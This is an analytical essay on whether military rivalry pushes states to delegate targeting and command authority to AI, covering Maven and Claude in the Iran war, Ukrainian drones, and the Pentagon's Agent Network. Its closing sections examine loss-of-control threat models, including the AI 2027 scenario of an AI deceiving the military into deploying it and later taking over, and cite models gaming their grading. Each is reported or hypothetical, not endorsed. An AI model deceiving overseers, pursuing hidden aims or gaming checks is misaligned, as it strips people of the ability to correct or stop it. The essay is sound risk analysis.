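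The war in Iran can explain only part of the move toward delegation. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said AI was allowing American forces to strike there at "unprecedented speed and scale". NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That experience could have persuaded officers that people were becoming the slowest part of the process. But the campaign began at the end of February, and the Pentagon approved the doctrine in April after years of work, so the war probably came too late to shape most of it.

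The war in Ukraine fits the timing better because it was under way throughout the later years of study. Russian jamming there could also give the United States a reason to delegate, since the Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could work where an enemy has cut communications.

Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that the new command is meant to fix a procurement system that cannot keep up with technology. Its stated mission stresses cheap uncrewed systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone cost. Russia had set up a drone branch by November 2025, so the Pentagon could have copied the idea, but Russia's branch is not among the published reasons.

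None of these five changes can be a response to the most detailed Chinese proposal for delegation, the essay on micro decision centres, because *PLA Daily* published it in November 2026, after all of them. American officials may have had secret intelligence about earlier Chinese or Russian systems, but they have not cited any.

Officials have said that the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing because the military will have to respond. These statements make it likely that credible news of a rival delegating authority to AI would affect American policy, but they do not show that there has been such news.

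The overdue update to Directive 3000.09 could provide better evidence. When Hegseth changes the directive, he must explain his reasons to the defence committees. If he relaxes a requirement for human judgment and cites intelligence that a rival no longer has humans approve strikes, that would be the first clear case of the United States delegating because a rival had. If he cites jamming, better software or procurement delays, the same change would have a different cause, and a promise of restraint from Beijing would do little to reverse it.

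## Could the pressure extend from weapons to command of forces?

Rivalry creates the most pressure to give AI the decisions that must be made within seconds, and most of these concern single weapons or groups of drones. Commanders who choose targets or direct a campaign have more time, so they are less likely to hand over their authority on purpose. They may still lose some of it in practice, because software now produces more recommendations than people can check. There is no public evidence that any military has given an AI system standing authority over a campaign. The argument that rivalry could end with AI systems in control of armed forces therefore relies on hypothetical scenarios for its last steps.

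### Single weapons and groups of drones

At the lowest level, software controls one weapon's final attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds, and jamming may cut its link to the pilot in that time. If a person has already picked the target, the software has authority over one attack for about half a minute.

A drone that also searches for its own target has far more authority. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, that Ukrainian forces tested ten such drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their communications link, used onboard AI to look for Russian soldiers, and killed some of them without anyone approving the attacks. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the claim, and Ukraine officially forbids the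 use of AI in the final stage of an interception.

The claim became public only in June 2026. If it is true, an important step in delegation was not publicly known for about two years. Drones that fly without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and Russian survivors on the ground could hardly have told whether a pilot was steering. However, Small Wars Journal points out that states may start adapting to such a report before anyone confirms it, so the news could create more pressure than the test did.

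In a group of drones, software also decides which drone attacks which target, in what order, and how many drones to sacrifice. Scharre told Rodriguez that swarms could attack from several directions at once, repair their own communications networks and react to an enemy at a speed and scale that people cannot match. A rival could see some of this coordination. If 50 drones rearrange themselves within a second of losing ten, software is almost certainly coordinating them, although an officer may still have approved the overall attack. The ratchet is most likely to work at this level, because software coordination is useful, fairly visible and hard for a slower opponent to counter.

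### Choosing and ranking targets

Speed matters less in choosing targets, at least fixed ones such as bridges. A missile launcher may be gone by the next day. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Maven with Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon had added in late 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

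A ranked target list is a form of decision support, but it can determine which targets are struck. If the list has 500 targets and the force has 60 missiles, a commander who follows the ranking strikes the 60th target and spares the 61st. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. When software ranks targets by importance, part of the judgment about whether a strike is wise has been made before the policy adviser sees the list. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners now ask AI to work out how to attack a set of targets, choose the weapons and build the kill chains.

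A rival can count the strikes and guess that software helped, but it can't see whether a person or the software chose the targets. Even the military that carried out a strike may not know. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

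### Directing a campaign

Whoever directs a campaign decides where to attack, what to hold in reserve and when to stop. These decisions usually take hours or weeks. If AI cut the planning from three days to three hours, a general could spend another hour reading the plan and lose very little. The argument for giving AI command because it is faster is therefore weakest at this level. To hand over these decisions, a military would need to believe that the software had better judgement than its generals.

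The evidence on AI's military judgement is mixed and partly out of date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites research from 2024 in which AI models much weaker than today's recommended pre-emptive strikes and rapid escalation in simulated conflicts, often without a clear strategic reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concedes that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational. In 2025 Major General William Taylor of the US Army said that he consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions affecting thousands of soldiers, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), but he kept the authority to ignore its answers.

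A rival would struggle to tell whether a person or a program had planned a campaign. It might notice moves that make no sense to human officers, like the blockade of a single port in RAND's wargame, but human commanders also make puzzling moves. The rival would probably copy AI command only after seeing a force known to use it win.

Nuclear retaliation is the main exception, because leaders may have only minutes to decide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. But Perimeter apparently left the launch to people, so it is a better precedent for automating the transfer of launch authority.

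### How a general-purpose model reaches a command post

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, the set of AI agents planned in Hegseth's January strategy, according to MeriTalk. Its history shows how frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, get into command software:

1. An AI company trains a model for general use, from writing letters to programming.
2. A defence contractor connects the model to military data. Palantir's Maven was drawing on 179 data sources at the US command for the Middle East in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*
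3. The military makes the software permanent. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote that making Maven a "program of record" would give it stable funding. Every regional command already used it, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported.
4. Agents begin to work without waiting for a question. Agent Network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

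As usual, the Pentagon says the software does not select or strike targets autonomously, so Agent Network is officially decision support. But an officer used to start the process by asking about a suspicious convoy, and now an agent can start it by flagging the convoy. This is a small step toward the future reportedly described in the April targeting doctrine.

Palantir's software can also pass an approved target to a weapon automatically, Rozouvan writes in *Special Report*. In one example, the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot had only to confirm by releasing the missile. A Palantir executive said the system could adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within the law. Removing the last human approval might therefore require a change of settings rather than a new system.

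A platform can also keep its permissions when the model inside it is replaced. The Arms Control Association reports that after Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon barred the company and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. An army would not normally give a new colonel a brigade simply because his predecessor was trusted with it, but a replacement model could immediately inherit any standing permission the platform has, even though a different company trained it.

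Many Pentagon offices are now building their own AI agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network says tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. According to the article, governing them all will be nearly impossible.

### Approving more than people can check

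On 16 September 2026 a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses were worried about fully autonomous weapons and also about AI shaping the decisions that lead to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the last one. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation and intervene in time, and said that AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

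Suppose software recommends 200 targets in a day and ten of them are wrong. An officer who has time to check 40 at random will find two of the errors on average. If the officer approves the other 160 unchecked, the software has in effect chosen those targets, even under a rule requiring human approval of every strike.

Mysyshyn's testimony is expert judgement rather than measurement. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. Other evidence supports the testimony, however. Just Security cites reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that people are especially likely to defer to flawed advice when they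 are short of time or unsure whether they may intervene. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that tests of AI models seldom detect this problem because they do not adequately examine how people use a model under stress.

Global Security Review defends the present system, in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike, and US Army doctrine leaves final approval to the commander. This is a good defense if those people have enough time. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 1,000 hours, a full week's work for 25 people. A large army can provide them, but militaries also value such software because it saves staff. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an American corps that used Maven to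 do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. A headquarters that had cut its staff that far could hardly spare 25 people for checking.

In June 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter asking Congress for a stricter standard, under which the person who approves a target would need enough time and information "to exercise genuine judgment". A military could test for this by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many its officers catch. A low rejection rate alone would not show whether the officers were careless or the software was very good.

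### From standing authority to loss of control

Some researchers fear that delegation could end in loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop the AI systems they had built. An AI system may have aims that its makers did not intend, yet behave well as long as people are able to correct it. If a military gives such a system standing authority, the system can use force without breaking into anything, because its orders are lawful and units are used to carrying them out. When warning signs appear, officials may wait too long to withdraw that authority. They have to weigh uncertain evidence about the software against the danger of being weaker than a rival, and withdrawing it would involve work such as rebuilding the staffs they dismissed.

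*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a slower version, "gradual disempowerment", in which no AI system needs to plan anything. Military leaders compare people with faster and perhaps cheaper software and "inevitably conclude" that the software should replace the people. Operations then become too complex for anyone to oversee. "Inevitably" is too strong, since the US Navy gave up its self-guided anti-ship Tomahawk. The paper also suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their forces. That would make sense if an army beyond human control endangered everyone, but verifying it would raise the same problems as verifying a ban on autonomous weapons.

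### The *AI 2027* scenario

AI 2027, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, presents the argument as a story. In August 2027, the American president wonders whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks. OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company, answers that its systems are fully obedient. Its researchers then find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

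In the fictional scenario AI 2027, an AI called Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons. Senior officers put aside their discomfort at taking people out of the loop and deploy Agent-5 throughout the armed forces. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing.

Rivalry speeds the handover twice in this story, once because the committee fears a real competitor and once because the officers fear weapons reported by Agent-5. In the second case, the software that will gain authority also supplies the evidence for granting it. Agent Network is similar in one respect, because the same agents search the intelligence and present the options. A military could protect itself by having people, or software from a different company, assess the rival separately.

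Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they present their scenario as one of many possible futures and call everything after 2026 much less certain. In a second ending they wrote, the United States switches to AI that is easier to monitor, and people stay in control despite the competition with China.

In the scenario, the Pentagon has begun to sign more contracts with OpenBrain by late 2026, though bureaucracy slows the integration. In reality, a frontier model was already helping the Pentagon rank targets in a war by early 2026. But nothing on the public record resembles the delegation that the scenario describes in 2028.

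There is evidence for the first steps in the argument. Command software includes frontier models, and researchers have observed models pursuing aims that nobody intended. AI 2027 cites an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. None of these cases involved military force. There is also some evidence that people approve AI recommendations without really checking them, though no military has published figures on this.

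The later links have much less support. No military is publicly known to have given a frontier model standing authority to use force, and the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis belong to older, purpose-built systems. The claim that fear of a rival would keep such authority in place after a warning rests mainly on theory and the fictional committee vote. An AI system using military authority to take control appears only in scenarios.

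### Narrow permissions, watchful leaders and other routes to power

One objection is that armies delegate only narrowly. Summers notes that automated air defences engage targets on their own only within narrow limits that people set in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) recommends similar limits for other machines, such as an uncrewed ground vehicle that takes risks to save a wounded soldier. Faulty software in one air-defence battery could kill many people but could not take control of an army.

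Many narrow permissions can still together create a larger risk. If copies of one model run 300 batteries, drone units and supply depots, each copy has little authority, but all of them have the same flaws and possibly the same unintended aims. The "micro decision centres" proposed in *PLA Daily* would carry this risk unless the PLA used different software in different units.

Leaders also want to keep control of their most important decisions. In April 2026 Trump told *Time* magazine that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that members of both parties in Congress called for such oversight in July. China's leaders strongly prefer centralized command. These preferences make a government unlikely to deliberately put a machine in charge of a campaign. They are less of an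 obstacle to gradual change, because a president can keep the final choice while one AI system writes both the plans and the intelligence summary.

The most serious objection is that an AI system might not need military authority to take over. In AI 2027, the AI kills humanity with a biological weapon after people have built it enough robots. The story puts people's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, months before the officers accept Agent-5. By the time they do, Agent-5 can out-argue and out-plan the government. Keeping a system that capable out of the chain of command would not be enough to stop it, and a much weaker system could not turn authority over a few batteries into lasting power.

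Military authority would matter most for systems between these extremes, which could run forces well but could not seize power by other means. A military under pressure from a rival would have strong reasons to use these systems. Keeping people in command also preserves a way to respond if an AI system gets out of control. Soldiers can cut the power to a data centre, as long as the order doesn't have to pass through the software they are trying to shut down.
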